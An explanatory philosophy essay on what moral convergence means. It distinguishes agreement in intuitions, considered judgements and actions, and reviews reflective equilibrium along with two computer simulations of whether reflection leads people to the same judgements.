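# What counts as moral convergence: agreement in intuitions, in considered judgements and in actions

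## The question, and the terms it uses

Moral convergence is a process by which people or societies that began with different moral views come to agree. The idea is used in ethics, political philosophy and metaethics, which asks what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives slavery as an example of a question that people once debated intensely and now find far less controversial, and capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and meat-eating as examples of questions that still divide them. People who agree on such a question can share a feeling about it, reach the same judgement for the same or different reasons, or merely act the same way.

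Suppose four communities with different traditions about animals all give up meat. People in community A feel that killing animals is wrong, and on reflection they judge it wrong because animals suffer. People in B have no such feeling, even when they watch a slaughter, but on reflection they reach the same judgement for the same reason. People in C judge the killing wrong because it makes the killer callous. People in D see nothing wrong with it and gave up meat because plant food became cheaper.

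Which of the four have converged depends on the measure used. Measured by the number of butchers' shops, all four have. If people are asked whether killing animals for food is wrong, only A, B and C have, and if they are also asked why, only A and B have. Anyone who thinks a moral view consists largely in how a person reacts to the animal and the knife may doubt that even A and B have converged.

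### Levels of agreement

An intuition, as the term is used here, is a moral reaction to a case or a principle that a person does not infer from anything else, and that can persist after the person has judged otherwise. Philosophers dispute the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) sorts the rival accounts into three families, which treat an intuition as a belief, a disposition to believe, or a separate kind of conscious state in which something seems true. David Lewis, an American philosopher, called intuitions "simply opinions". If he is right, A and B have the same intuition, since people in both communities believe that killing animals is wrong, and the definition alone resolves half of the puzzle.

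Lewis's usage is a problem because a person's beliefs and intuitions can differ. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. The moral philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested that some moral intuitions may be like this, keeping their appeal even when we have theoretical grounds for rejecting them. Brun (2013), in *Reflective Equilibrium Without Intuitions?*, describes a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the well-being they produce, considering whether to throw a heavy man off a bridge to save several other people. Throwing him off may still seem wrong to her, although she regards the belief that it is wrong as unjustified. She has the intuition without the belief, which is the reverse of the people in B.

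A considered judgement is a moral judgement that someone makes in good circumstances for judging. The term comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1999) presumes that the person has "the ability, the opportunity, and the desire to reach a correct decision". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives an example of each condition, in the same order: being reasonably well informed, not being scared or upset, and not standing to gain or lose by the answer. A cattle farmer's opinion of slaughter therefore does not qualify, because the farmer's income depends on it. Neither does the opinion of an investor in lentils, who could profit if people ate less meat. Someone upset by film from an abattoir cannot make a considered judgement about slaughter until they have calmed down.

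Rawls would also discard judgements that people make with hesitation. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, objected that a description of someone's moral capacity should not begin by leaving part of it out. The objection also applies to convergence, because a survey that discarded every hesitant answer might show full agreement between two communities when half the people in each were unsure.

These conditions restrict the circumstances in which a judgement is made, not its content. A calm, informed and disinterested person can still be badly wrong, and critics have pointed out that even the judgement that killing at random is a duty could qualify as considered. Considered judgements are also open to revision. In the method that Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a person starts from considered judgements, then adjusts judgements and principles until they fit each other.

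A considered judgement need not be an intuition, although critics of that method often use the two terms interchangeably. Members of community B infer that killing animals is wrong from what they know about suffering, so their view is not an intuition, but it could still meet all of Rawls's conditions. Brun similarly argues that reflective equilibrium needs starting commitments with some credibility of their own, and that these need not be intuitions. A single state of mind may also count as both, for example if people in community A are calm and well informed when killing strikes them as wrong, and they believe that it is wrong.

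Rawls held that people have considered judgements at every level of generality, so being general does not distinguish a principle from a judgement. Brun instead calls a claim a principle if it is part of a moral theory and a judgement if a person is actually committed to it, so "It is wrong to cause suffering for the sake of a meal" can be either. People can also share a principle, in the sense that it correctly describes how they judge, without being able to state it. Rawls compares the sense of justice with the sense of grammar. Native speakers recognise well-formed sentences of their language, though few could write down the rules that would pick them out.

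The verdict is the answer on a case: permitted, forbidden or required. The reason is what the judge thinks makes that answer right. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, distinguishes the two when he compares moral theories, which can agree on every verdict and still give incompatible explanations of why the wrong acts are wrong. A and C similarly agree in their verdict about meat but give different reasons for it.

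Motivation is whatever moves a person to act. It may differ from the reason the person would give for the verdict, or be missing altogether. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on the long-run future by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, mentions people who come to believe they are obligated to give to charity but still do not give. Action is what people do, regardless of their reasons or motivation.

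| Level | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition about killing animals | Seems wrong | Nothing seems amiss | Could be either | Nothing seems amiss |
| Verdict, as a considered judgement | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Reason for the verdict | Animals suffer | Animals suffer | Killing coarsens the killer | Sees nothing that would make it wrong |
| Principle that would fit | Do not cause suffering for the sake of a meal | Do not cause suffering for the sake of a meal | Do not do what makes you callous | No rule against killing animals for food |
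| Motivation for stopping | Moral conviction | Moral conviction | Moral conviction | Price |
| Action | Stops eating meat | Stops eating meat | Stops eating meat | Stops eating meat |

Two of the rows are partly stipulated. The story does not settle what people in C feel, because they disagree with A and B about reasons and would do so whatever they felt. The motivation row assumes that people in A, B and C stopped because of their judgements. They might instead have thought killing wrong for generations and stopped only when lentils got cheap. They would then differ from D in judgement but resemble it in motive.

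### What "they converged" leaves out

The claim "they converged" is incomplete until we specify who converged, on what, under which conditions, how closely, and how far apart they started.

Published claims differ even about who or what is supposed to converge. Forethought asks about most people with power, since they would shape the future. Other writers look mainly at moral philosophers, who have had the training and time to reflect. Baumann considers a set of theories in their best versions, which could turn out to agree without anyone having changed their mind.

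The things said to converge vary more. Rawls wanted a conception of justice that "tends to make our considered judgments of justice converge". He added that if people already weigh competing claims alike, it does not matter for practical purposes that they cannot formulate the principles behind their convictions. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, examines two other philosophers who appeal to convergence. Michael Smith expects it in the desires people would have if they were fully rational. Michael Huemer finds it in history, and insists that moral beliefs have changed as well as practices. Derek Parfit, whom Baumann criticises, argued that three families of moral theory agree about which acts are right and wrong. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. For instance, a fall in meat sales is direct evidence about practice but only indirect evidence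 about belief.

Philosophers also disagree about what moral disagreement is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jane thinks that meat-eating is wrong and Eric denies it. Some philosophers think Jane and Eric hold beliefs that cannot both be true, while others think moral convictions are attitudes such as desires, and that the two disagree because their attitudes clash. Those who hold the second view will look for convergence in attitudes, and will see judgement and motivation as more closely connected than the table suggests. Both camps largely recognise the same cases as moral disagreements and expect them to show up in similar behaviour, so the dispute is less of an obstacle than it sounds.

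Most of the vagueness is about the conditions under which people agree. Actual convergence is agreement that people do reach. Idealised convergence is agreement that they would reach under stated better conditions, such as full information and long reflection, whether or not they ever get there. Either can occur without the other. If people in A and D disagree today only because nobody in D has learnt how animals suffer, they would converge under better conditions but have not yet done so. Actual agreement among people who have reflected very little could also disappear as they reflect more. Forethought illustrates this with two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction. They will still be close together, but that gives little reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles.

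Small differences in how ideal conditions are defined can change how a disagreement is classified. Hassan calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist among people who are rational, willing to adjust their views to new evidence, and fully informed of the relevant non-moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls a disagreement radical if it would persist in the most favourable circumstances that human inquirers could hope to achieve. Human inquirers may have no hope of learning every relevant fact, so a dispute could be radical without being fundamental. The same entry notes that philosophers have no settled list of the shortcomings that ideal conditions would remove, and emotion is hard to place. If emotion distorts moral judgement, ideal conditions would correct for the revulsion that people in A feel at a slaughter, but if it helps people notice what matters,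 the people in B are missing something. One cannot say what the two communities would think under ideal conditions without first deciding which view of emotion is right.

Forethought uses the phrase "reasonably good conditions", which it admits is vague, to mean that nothing major would stop people from producing a very good future if most of them were motivated to. This condition concerns what people are able to bring about, and implies little about how well they have reasoned.

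How close the agreement has to be depends on what it is for. People in B, who go by suffering, might permit killing oysters while people in A still recoil from it, and few would call that a failure to converge unless the argument had been about oysters. Hassan similarly allows that a single irresolvable dispute over whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity would not undermine moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels. Forethought's standard is much stricter. Two people who both accept classical utilitarianism, on which the best future is the one with the most happiness, may still disagree too much to settle on a future that both would call mostly great. They would also have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or other physical structure produce them most efficiently.

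The parties' starting points also matter. Agreement between A and B is unremarkable if they were one village until a generation ago, but it needs explaining if they had no contact and no common religion or moral vocabulary. Hassan uses this point against Smith, whose argument needs cases in which the parties came from radically different cultures, but people who argue with each other about morality often share a background. Starting points can differ even more widely. Forethought raises the possibility that humans would converge with one another, while aliens and AI systems, having started elsewhere, would not converge with them.

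### Convergence, agreement and truth

Convergence is the process of coming to agree, so communities that have always agreed have not converged. The four communities in the meat example must therefore start with different traditions. If they had all eaten the same animals in the same way and then all stopped, their conduct would have agreed both before and after, and they would only have moved in parallel. If they once followed different rules about which animals people might kill and for what purpose, then their conduct, at least, has converged.

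Neither the process nor the state guarantees truth. Hassan cites a 1936 experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif projected a spot of light in a dark room so that it appeared to move. People saw very different movements at first, but their judgements tended to converge when they had to describe what they saw to a group. A wish not to stand out explains this at least as well as more accurate perception does. Forethought points out that people who see moral history as moving in the right direction are judging it by values that the same history gave them.

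Some philosophers connect truth with convergence. David Wiggins proposed that if something is true, it will "under favourable circumstances command convergence". This is a substantive claim, which a definition of convergence should neither assume nor rule out. It would let someone argue from a lack of convergence in favourable circumstances to the lack of a truth, but not from convergence to truth. Bernard Williams, whom Hassan discusses, thought that human beings might well come to share an ethical outlook, but that it would be a mistake to think that the way things are had guided them to it, as it might in science.

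The notion of moral convergence is used in forecasts and in arguments about moral truth. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power will come to understand what is good and be motivated to promote it, an outcome they call WAM-convergence (for "widespread, accurate, and motivational"). Smith and Huemer take past convergence as evidence for moral realism, while its opponents appeal to the disagreements that remain. For both uses, it matters whether communities like B, C and D count as having converged with A. If they do, a forecaster has to consider what D will do when meat is cheap again, and a realist has to explain how a change in prices could be evidence about right and wrong.

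## Whether reflection brings people with different intuitions to the same judgements

People in communities A and D disagree about whether killing animals for food is wrong. Whether they would agree after enough reflection depends partly on what reflection involves. Most moral and political philosophers use the method of reflective equilibrium as their account of reflection, and much of the debate about whether reflection makes people converge is about it.

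### How the method works

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s, before it had its name. He asked what justifies a rule of inference, and answered that we adjust our rules and the inferences we accept to fit each other. We may give up a rule because it allows an inference we won't accept, or give up an inference because it breaks a rule we want to keep. He thought the resulting agreement between rules and inferences was all the justification either needed.

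Rawls replaced accepted inferences with considered judgements, and rules with moral principles. Suppose a woman in D holds the principle that people may do as they like with the animals they own. She judges that her neighbour may slaughter his pig but may not torture it. The second judgement conflicts with her principle, so she has to give one of them up. She might amend the principle so that owners may kill their animals but may not hurt them without a good purpose. Then she has to ask whether the slaughter was painless and whether bacon is a good enough purpose, and she may have to revise her judgement about the slaughter too. She keeps revising until no conflicts remain. No judgement is exempt from revision, and Rawls called even our firmest convictions, such as those against religious intolerance, only "provisional fixed points".

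A person who considers only principles that roughly match what she already thinks reaches a narrow equilibrium. The political philosopher Carl Knight, in his chapter *Reflective Equilibrium* (2017), points out that she would then have little to say to anyone who asked what justified her principles, since they would only express the opinions she started with. To reach a wide equilibrium, she would have to consider every principle that her judgements might plausibly fit, together with all the relevant philosophical arguments. These arguments include thought experiments and devices such as Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. They also draw on background theories, for example about what a person is or how societies work. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider all these principles and arguments, and compared his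 own theory with only a few rivals.

Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version further, required background theories to have some support of their own. Suppose a man in A defends the principle that it is wrong to kill animals by appealing to a theory that animals are persons, but believes the theory only because killing them seems wrong to him. The theory adds nothing to his case. It would add something if it rested on separate judgements, for instance about what memory has to do with being a person. It might then also persuade someone in D, who has no feeling against killing animals but agrees about memory. Freivogel (2023) notes in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* that the method was widened partly to make disagreements more tractable.

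Philosophers disagree about how much reflection may change a person's judgements. On what Michael DePaul calls the conservative reading, people revise judgements only to remove incoherence, and what they give up depends on how committed they were to each judgement at the start. DePaul remarked that a machine could perhaps do this. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), defends a radical reading, on which reflection may overturn firm judgements and draw on experiences other than argument. His example is a film about the lives of black working-class women, which might make up for gaps in the experience of a white middle-class man. If the conservative reading is right, A and D will probably end up near their firmest initial judgements. On the radical reading, their judgements could change a great deal, though not necessarily towards agreement.

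Each equilibrium described so far belongs to a single person. In his later work Rawls called an equilibrium general if everyone affirms the same conception of justice in their considered judgements, and full if it is both wide and general. He meant a political conception that people with different religions and philosophies could each accept for their own reasons. The definition describes agreement but gives no reason to expect that people who reflect separately will reach it.

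### One equilibrium or many

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), distinguished intrapersonal convergence, where one person could reach only one equilibrium from a given starting point, from interpersonal convergence, where different people would reach the same one. If even one person could reach several equilibria, there is no guarantee that different people would reach the same one. If the woman in D could end up either permitting slaughter or condemning it, a twin who began with all the same opinions could too, and the method would not ensure that they reached the same judgement.

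Rawls accepted that even one person might have no unique reflective equilibrium, and that the course of reflection might affect the principles a person settled on. Critics have treated this as a defect. David Copp objected that if considered judgements can change while the facts stay the same, they are an unstable standard of justification. D. W. Haslett objected that when two principles contradict each other, coherence requires us to drop one but does not determine which.

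Knight replies to Copp that no conception of morality is indisputably superior to its rivals, so it is reasonable to let people change their minds after hearing arguments or having new experiences. He replies to Haslett that no method could choose between moral principles without relying on someone's judgement. These may be good defences of reflective equilibrium as a way of justifying beliefs, but they imply that it need not produce agreement, and Knight openly concedes this. He imagines two complete, coherent packages of judgements, principles and background theories that contradict each other. Someone who accepts the first after full reflection does so because they believe it, but another person could follow the same procedure and accept the second.

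Kelly and McGrath granted for the sake of argument that each person has only one reflective equilibrium. They argued that people who followed the method faultlessly could still diverge, because they begin with different judgements. They added that one might well think this a fault in the method, since a good method of inquiry should bring rational people closer together over time.

T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, has a reply that applies to this worry. Suppose a man in A and a woman in D have each reached equilibrium and find that they disagree. According to Scanlon, he need not conclude that she is justified merely because she followed the method conscientiously. He should look for where they diverged. They might have started from different judgements or made different adjustments later, or one of them might have considered a principle that the other had not. He can then ask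 which of them made the better decision at that point, and whether he should now change his own. If he finds no fault with either decision, Scanlon would accept that two conflicting views can be equally justified, which he regards as pluralism rather than relativism. This procedure gives people who disagree a reason to reflect again, but they will agree only if at least one of them finds something to revise.

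### Whether reflection removes bizarre judgements

Kelly and McGrath also argued that reflective equilibrium can leave unreasonable views in place. The judgement that killing at random is a duty could meet Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement and, they thought, survive the later adjustments. In science, by contrast, they argued that if someone with baseless opinions about fruit flies studied the flies by the best scientific procedures, we would expect the opinions to disappear, and any that survived would no longer be unreasonable. They concluded that moral reflection should start only from judgements that already have some justification. The important question is then how to recognise those judgements, which reflective equilibrium does not answer.

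If they are right, a person who believes in random killing could reflect faultlessly and remain as far from everyone else as before. Knight gives several reasons to doubt this. Wide reflection, which includes rival principles and background theories, is very likely to expose such a judgement. If the judgement survives, the person already held it before reflecting, so the method did not lead them to it. Science is also a less reliable filter than the example suggests. Knight imagines a student of fruit flies who believes that God created the flies within the last 10,000 years and that it is a religious duty to ignore all contrary evidence. The student might well keep these beliefs after following the best scientific procedures, and the procedures would not make the beliefs reasonable.

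*Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt 2022) explains in more detail how reflection would remove the judgement in favour of random killing. A person in wide equilibrium has to answer the reasons against a belief, rather than simply insist on it, and show that their whole position is at least as plausible as its rivals. There are many arguments against random killing, such as those from human rights and the Golden Rule, and people are firmly committed to their premises. It is hard to think of even one argument in favour whose premises are all credible. Keeping the judgement would mean making exceptions throughout the rest of one's moral views. Rechnitzer and Schmidt are confident enough in this process to drop Rawls's conditions on starting judgements altogether, partly because those conditions might exclude judgements such as "I am being treated unfairly here".

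This reply works only if the believer in random killing already shares enough commitments with everyone else, which Rechnitzer and Schmidt acknowledge is an empirical assumption. The dispute about meat is different, because each side has many commitments and serious arguments to support it. A woman in D could make her views more coherent without moving closer to A. Reflection may therefore be better at correcting isolated opinions than at settling disputes between large groups. Rechnitzer and Schmidt also concede that if the judgement about killing survived in someone's wide equilibrium, it would be reasonable for that person, while others could reach a different equilibrium and act on it.

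### A simulation of people reflecting alone

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) argue in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* that even people with the same starting point can diverge, because the method of reflective equilibrium does not specify how to resolve a conflict between a principle and an intuition. They built a computer model to find out how much this affects convergence.

In the model, a case is a string of answers to yes/no questions. For killing an animal for food, the questions might be whether the animal can feel pain, whether the killer has other food, and whether the killer raised the animal. A well-fed farmer slaughtering her own cow is YYY, and a starving hunter shooting a deer is YNN. If oysters feel nothing, a starving forager gathering wild ones is NNN. Three questions give eight possible cases.

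A principle consists of a centre case and a tolerance, the largest share of features in which a case may differ from the centre and still fall under the principle. Suppose four people start with the same principle about which killings are wrong, with YYY as its centre and a tolerance of one third. Under it, a killing is wrong if it differs from the farmer's (YYY) in at most one of the three features, so YYY, YYN, YNY and NYY are wrong and the other four cases are permitted.

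Some cases also carry an intuition label, either "accept" (the case intuitively falls under the principle, so here the killing seems wrong) or "reject". Suppose the four people share a single intuition, that it is wrong to shoot the deer even when starving, and they consider this case first. Their principle permits the shooting because YNN differs from YYY in two features.

The four people can handle the clash in different ways. The first suppresses the intuition and keeps the principle. The second raises the tolerance to two thirds. The other two move the centre, changing as few features as they can, but one moves it to YYN and the other to YNY. All four then sort the remaining cases by their principles, with no further intuitions to consider.

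| Case | Suppresses the intuition | Raises the tolerance | Moves centre to YYN | Moves centre to YNY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YYY: well-fed farmer, own cow | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| YYN: well-fed hunter, deer | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Permitted |
| YNY: starving farmer, own cow | Wrong | Wrong | Permitted | Wrong |
| NYY: well-fed farmer, own oysters | Wrong | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted |
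| YNN: starving hunter, deer | Permitted | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| NYN: well-fed forager, wild oysters | Permitted | Wrong | Wrong | Permitted |
| NNY: starving farmer, own oysters | Permitted | Wrong | Permitted | Wrong |
| NNN: starving forager, wild oysters | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

All four are now in equilibrium, since each has a verdict on every case and a principle that fits all the verdicts. They began with the same principle and the same intuition, and they agree on two of the eight cases. The model also lets people postpone a case, but here that would have the same result as suppressing the intuition, because a postponed case eventually loses its label.

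People who handle clashes in the same way can still end with different principles only because they took the cases in a different order. In the model, a case that someone has accepted stays accepted. Suppose two people both prefer to move the centre. One has already judged that the well-fed hunter acts wrongly, so she cannot move the centre to YNY, which would permit what he does. The other has already condemned the starving farmer who kills her cow, so he cannot move the centre to YYN. Philosophers' judgements about real thought experiments can also depend on order.

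The number of possible equilibria grows quickly with the number of features. With n features there are 2^n possible centres, and each centre has n − 1 tolerances that include some cases but not all. That makes (n − 1) × 2^n non-trivial equilibria, or 16 in the example above. Baumgaertner and Lassiter used five features, which give 32 cases and 4 × 32 = 128 non-trivial equilibria. If two people each reached one of these at random, they would have a 1 in 128 chance (about 0.8%) of reaching the same one.

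Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents who did not interact, and counted how many different equilibria each group reached. They designed the process so that every agent was sure to reach an equilibrium, which meant the count could be anything from one to ten. Some agents strongly preferred one way of handling clashes. One such agent moved the centre 94% of the time and used each of the other three methods 2% of the time. Other agents chose at random. The share of cases with intuitions ranged from 2% to 100%.

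When the agents had little in common, the number was close to ten on average. Different starting principles had an especially bad effect on the results. Averaged over the other settings, the best result for agents with different starting principles was worse than the worst result for agents with the same one.

Agents with the same starting principle diverged more as they had more intuitions, even when they all had the same ones. Each intuition can conflict with the principle, and two agents can respond to the same conflict differently. Agents who changed their tolerance converged more than those who moved the centre, because they had fewer options. Some of them, however, lowered their tolerance so far that they accepted no cases, not even their own centre case.

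The group came close to a single equilibrium only when its members shared almost everything that could affect the outcome:

- the starting principle;
- the disposition to handle clashes in a particular way;
- a ranking of which features matter most;
- the proportion of cases about which they had intuitions;
- the order in which they considered the cases.

When Baumgaertner and Lassiter discuss how likely this is in real life, they add intuitions to the things people would need to share, and say it would be extremely surprising if people shared them all.

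Most of the runs assigned intuitions to cases at random, which exaggerates the difficulty of reaching agreement if real moral intuitions follow patterns. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried basing intuitions on one feature, so that only cases with that feature could seem acceptable and only cases without it could seem unacceptable. This helped agents agree when they had few intuitions, but made no discernible difference once they had intuitions about more than about a tenth of the cases.

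Counting distinct equilibria is also a strict test, because two agents who disagree about only two of the 32 cases can still count as having diverged. To check whether the agents had nearly converged, Baumgaertner and Lassiter used a looser standard, under which two principles overlap substantially if they have the same tolerance and their centres differ in no more than two features. More often than not, the principles did not overlap substantially even by that standard.

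The model leaves out much of what defenders of wide equilibrium rely on. Its agents have no background theories, hold only one principle each, and never reconsider a verdict. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that they chose these simplifications to make equilibrium easier to reach, and that real people should therefore do no better. That seems right about whether each person reaches an equilibrium, but it is less clear that real people would do no better at reaching the same one. If the woman who condemned the well-fed hunter could reconsider, the order in which she met the cases would matter less. Baumgaertner and Lassiter acknowledge that the rules that guarantee each agent an equilibrium may also make it harder for agents to agree.

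### A model that rewards simple theories

Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published a different model in 2021, in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, and Freivogel used it to study convergence. An agent in this model has all the relevant sentences available from the start, together with the arguments that connect them. It also has a set of commitments, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory, which is a set of sentences meant to systematise them. The model scores each combination on three criteria. Account measures how well the theory's implications match the current commitments, systematicity measures how much the theory implies relative to its size, and faithfulness measures how close the current commitments are to the initial ones. The total score is

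Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. The agent picks the best theory for its commitments, then the best commitments given that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes.

Freivogel illustrates the process with three judgements about killing one person to save five. A judge may not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from a mob. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. A bystander on a bridge may not push a fat man in front of the trolley to save five. The principle that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing one implies the first and third judgements but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the agent adopts the principle and reverses its judgement about diverting the trolley. Faithfulness has the weight of 0.10, so abandoning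 an initial judgement counts only slightly against adopting the principle.

For the main simulations, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences and their negations. Two agents shared each set and the same weights but started with different, randomly chosen commitments. Freivogel counted only equilibria in which the score was as high as possible and the theory implied exactly the agent's commitments. Of the 26,000 agents, 13,621 could reach at least one such equilibrium, and 77% of those agents could reach only one. In 2,444 pairs, both agents could reach only one equilibrium, and in 27% of those pairs it was the same one.

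Freivogel also measured partial agreement. Two positions are compatible if a person could hold both without contradiction, and the share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after it. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a contradiction lowers the score more than a point that only one position addresses. The results depended on the weights.

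| Weights: account, systematicity, faithfulness | Same equilibrium | Compatible, before and after | Similarity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.53, 0.59 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.56, 0.57 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 |

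The rise in compatibility overstates how much the agents converged. An agent's initial commitments can contradict each other once the arguments are taken into account, and Freivogel counts such an agent as incompatible with everyone. Part of the increase therefore comes from agents removing contradictions within their own views, which they could do without moving closer to each other. The similarity scores do not have this problem, and they rose much less.

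Freivogel attributes the gain in agreement to systematicity, because the demand for simple and powerful theories leaves fewer theories to choose from. The compatibility figures fit this explanation, since they are best where systematicity has the most weight. But faithfulness seems to matter as well. In the two rows where systematicity is 0.20, more pairs reach the same equilibrium and similarity rises more when faithfulness has a lower weight. In this model, people converge more if they are willing to give up the judgements they started with. Someone who thinks a recurring moral intuition is evidence would see this as a serious loss, even if it brings agreement. Critics often blame divergence on how closely the method keeps to its starting points, a charge Freivogel (2024) discusses in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?*.

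Some critics go further and say that reflective equilibrium could justify anything. To test this, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments, each built from seven sentences, and tried all 2,186 possible starting positions for each set. In the median set, 870 starting positions led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria, so reflection removed most of the variety. Yet in all 30 sets, every sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and rejected in another. If "killing animals for food is wrong" had been one of the seven sentences, some starting positions would have led to accepting it and others to rejecting it.

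### Why the two models give different results

The two studies measure agreement differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter count how many equilibria ten agents reach, while Freivogel compares agents in pairs and gives credit for partial agreement. Even if any two people matched about a quarter of the time, ten people would rarely all match. Freivogel expects agreement on a single equilibrium to become less likely as the number of people grows.

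The agents also reason differently. Freivogel's agents see all the sentences at once, can revise any commitment, and prefer simple theories. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents take cases one at a time, cannot go back on a verdict, and gain nothing from simplicity. They also have intuitions, which Freivogel's model omits. The two agents in each of Freivogel's pairs accept the same arguments and weigh the three criteria identically, but people in A and D might disagree about both.

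Moral philosophers have no single agreed description of the method, so it is hard to say which model is closer to what they do. For this reason, Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against ranking the two models. Beisbart and Brun, two of the older model's designers, have returned to the underlying question in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024). Both models are also very small. Freivogel notes that one detailed application of the method, to a precautionary principle, involves more than a hundred elements, and expects realistic cases to have many more equilibria than a model with seven sentences.

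Neither model gives much reason to expect people who reflect alone to reach the same judgements. Freivogel's results suggest that their judgements may still move somewhat closer together, and Freivogel concludes that we should accept that more than one position can be justified.

Real people do not usually reflect alone. Knight thinks we should take other people's moral judgements seriously and try to explain where they differ from our own, but that each person must make the final decision for themselves. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who told each other their principles and verdicts would converge faster and more reliably. Freivogel leaves open whether interaction would produce consensus or polarisation.

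Interaction can also lead people to agree for reasons unrelated to the merits of the view, as may have happened with the people who watched Sherif's spot of light. Baumgaertner and Lassiter mention teachers who tell students which verdict on a thought experiment most philosophers accept, and courts that have to follow earlier decisions. Precedent would make the judges in the meat example agree, but they might be following a principle that the first court adopted only because it heard the starving farmer's case before the well-fed hunter's.

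## Whether shared judgements are enough when intuitions still differ

After reflection, communities A and B both judge that killing animals for food is wrong because animals suffer. But they still react differently to a slaughter, which seems wrong to people in A and leaves people in B unmoved. Whether they have fully converged depends on what an intuition is and whether a person's intuitions are part of her values.

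### What people in A have and people in B lack

If intuitions are opinions, as David Lewis thought, A and B have the same intuition, so the problem disappears. The usual objection is what Nimtz (2010) calls the argument from intuition without belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intuition illustrates it with paradoxes, in which a statement often still seems true to someone who has worked out that it is false. George Bealer concluded that an intuition is a separate kind of mental state, an intellectual "seeming". His example is one of de Morgan's laws in logic, which often seems neither true nor false at first and then, after a moment's reflection, just seems true.

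In *Moral Knowledge*, Michael Huemer (2005) defends a similar account, defining an intuition as the way something seems when we think about it, before we reason from other beliefs. Such appearances can mislead, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where one of two equal lines looks longer even after we have measured both. Similarly, slaughter might go on seeming wrong to people in A even if someone convinced them that it was permissible. People in B, by contrast, are like someone who has measured two lines that look equal and found that one is longer.

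Peter van Inwagen proposed that some intuitions are something between a belief and a seeming, a tendency that makes a claim attractive without making us accept it. The proposal needs a restriction, because people are disposed to believe many things that are not intuitive. For example, someone who would see a dog if they turned their head is disposed to believe that a dog is nearby. Ernest Sosa's version counts only a disposition to believe a claim merely from understanding it. Bealer objects that someone could have that disposition about an axiom of set theory throughout a drive home in heavy traffic without having any intuitions.

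The account one chooses determines who has the intuition that killing animals for food is wrong.

| An intuition is | People in A | People in B |
|---|---|---|
| Any belief | Have it | Have it |
| A belief that the person did not consciously infer | Have it | Lack it |
| A disposition to believe something merely from understanding it | Have it | Lack it, since they also need the argument about suffering |
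| An intellectual seeming that does not depend on inference | Have it, if their reaction does not depend on beliefs about suffering | Lack it |
| An emotion that presents an act as wrong | Have it | Lack it |

Antti Kauppinen defends the view in the last row. As Bedke explains in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, Kauppinen thinks that emotion accounts for the emotional tone and motivating power of moral intuitions better than intellect does.

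Some of these answers could change without anyone feeling differently about slaughter. Suppose the grandchildren of people in B believe that killing animals is wrong but have forgotten the argument. Brun points out that it is unclear whether a belief counts as an intuition if the person inferred it but has forgotten how. The grandchildren never inferred it, so under the second row they would have the same intuition as people in A, even though slaughter still doesn't disturb them. Some philosophers avoid this result by not counting beliefs that come from memory or from what other people say as intuitions.

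On Huemer's account, the difference between A and B is also smaller than it looks. He says "Enjoyment is better than suffering" expresses an intuition but "Abortion is wrong" does not, even for people who believe it, because that belief depends on other beliefs. People in B may well find the claim about suffering intuitive, and their judgement about meat may start from it. If so, A and B share a basic intuition about suffering and differ only in their intuitions about killing.

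### The argument that shared judgements suffice

Suppose that A and B do differ in their intuitions about killing. There is a short argument that they have converged anyway:

1. A person's values are what she endorses on reflection.
2. An intuition is material for reflection, not its result.
3. So people who endorse the same things on reflection share the same values, even if their intuitions differ.

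The argument depends mainly on the first premise. The second explains why having an intuition does not in itself amount to endorsing something. Here "the same things" has to include reasons as well as verdicts, because people who agree for different reasons raise a separate problem.

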